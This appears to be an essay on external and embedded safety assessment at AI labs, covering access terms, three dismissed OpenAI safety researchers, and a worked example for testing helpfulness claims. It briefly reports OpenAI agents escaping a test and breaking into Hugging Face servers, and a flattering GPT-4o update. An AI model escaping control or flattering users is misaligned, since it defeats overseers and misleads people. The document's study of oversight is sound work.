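OpenAI used to require its outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the contracts and says the requirement was meant to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which left little time to act on what they found.

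The labs offered more access after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

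METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR described what was missing, so readers know how much was withheld, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

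OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors with narrower jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors were well chosen but the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is unpaid and must leave out anything it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will report publicly which of its access requests OpenAI refused.

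| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during training, and the systems that monitor for it | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | Six weeks, starting in December 2026 |
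| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that gives its team four months. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. These are real rights that Meta's researchers would have welcomed. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is less reason for it when the finding is that users are growing lonelier.

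These programmes deal with safety, mostly with whether models misbehave or escape control, and none sets out to test whether assistants benefit the people who use them. METR's published reviews of the two labs cover sabotage, automated research and monitoring. Transluce comes closest to users' interests, because a model that manipulates people is bad for them, but it will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests rather than what happens to users. OpenAI gets outside advice on wellbeing from a council of experts and a network of physicians. Advisers can improve a product a great deal, but they don't have an assessor's right to publish findings the company dislikes.

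METR's study at Anthropic examined one kind of helpfulness, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, because faster AI research could be dangerous. No announced assessment examines as closely whether Claude or ChatGPT helps someone who asks about her marriage. Even Meta's court-ordered auditor has a clearer duty to users, since it must check features meant to protect teenagers.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

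Outside evaluators often need a lab's staff to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

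OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

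The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it after she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

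OpenAI continued that work, signing a new agreement with METR the following month. It gave assessors narrower access than Altman had promised, but security concerns could explain that just as well as the dispute does. Outsiders can't settle who is right about the dismissals without seeing OpenAI's evidence, which it may have legal reasons to keep private. Whoever is right, an employee who finds an awkward result and doesn't know which rule the three broke has a reason to keep the result to herself.

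The November terms make such conversations even harder, because Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance and must involve the company before any substantial discussion with others who approach it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In the lawsuits against social media companies, internal messages provided much of the best evidence of what staff believed.

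### Testing the claim that users find a model helpful

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes taking a developer's safety claim and trying to verify or falsify it. The same method would work for a claim about benefit. Suppose a lab announces that users rate its new model as helpful, citing a survey in which 85% of current users say so, up from 80% for the old model.

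An evaluator could first ask what result the lab agreed in advance to treat as a failure. Without such a condition, the lab might present a score of 78% as a success by announcing it as "nearly eight in ten". A useful condition specifies the people, the measure and the threshold. For example, the lab might commit to withdrawing its claim if a smaller share of everyone who starts using the assistant finds the new model helpful than found the old one helpful.

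Under that condition, the lab must count people who have left. Suppose it randomly gives the old model to 1,000 new users and the new model to another 1,000, then surveys all of them after three months and gets these invented results.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Still using it | 800 | 600 |
| Found it helpful, among those still using it | 640 (80%) | 510 (85%) |
| Stopped using it | 200 | 400 |
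| Found it helpful, among those who stopped | 80 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
| Found it helpful, among all 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 670 (67%) |

The announcement is accurate, but the new model is worse for the people who tried it. Its rating rose because more of the dissatisfied users left. In a real survey, the lab would have to ask people why they stopped using the model, since some would have finished what they came to do.

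Three months is also long enough to ask whether people followed the advice and whether they regret it. Labs replace their models so often that a longer holdout could outlast the model being tested. It may make more sense to test a training method, such as rewarding thumbs-up ratings. For each of several releases, the lab would repeat the last stage of training without that method and give the resulting version to a small group. This would cost more than a survey. Someone would also need to check a sample of the answers for errors users missed.

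People outside the launch team should analyse the results, preferably without knowing which group had the new model. In the mock lawsuits, people seemed to become biased as they read the evidence. Calling the groups A and B until the analysis is finished would remove that problem with almost no extra work.

The lab would also have to promise to publish whatever it found. If it runs ten independent surveys, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only the successful survey has no way to know about the other nine. As far as the public can tell, none of the five self-assessments in the earlier table had a failure condition set in advance or a promise to publish regardless of the result.

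### The case for letting labs assess themselves

Labs have good reasons, including speed, to do much of this work themselves. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, while Transluce's first review will take six weeks. A lab that waited for outside approval before fixing a harmful model would leave users worse off.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold information. People who tell ChatGPT that they are thinking about suicide don't expect a visiting researcher to read it, and a lab can use software to count such conversations without passing them to anyone. Anthropic also keeps information from the public because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That matters less here, because survey results on whether people regret a chatbot's advice wouldn't help malicious actors, although a competitor might want them.

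Labs also have expertise and equipment that outsiders lack. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make them with further training. Few outside groups could have run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

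A lab could use the same arrangement for claims that its AI benefits users. The lab would keep the conversations and run the surveys, while outsiders agreed on the questions and on what result would count as failure before anyone saw the answers. This would take little of the lab's time and wouldn't expose anyone's messages.
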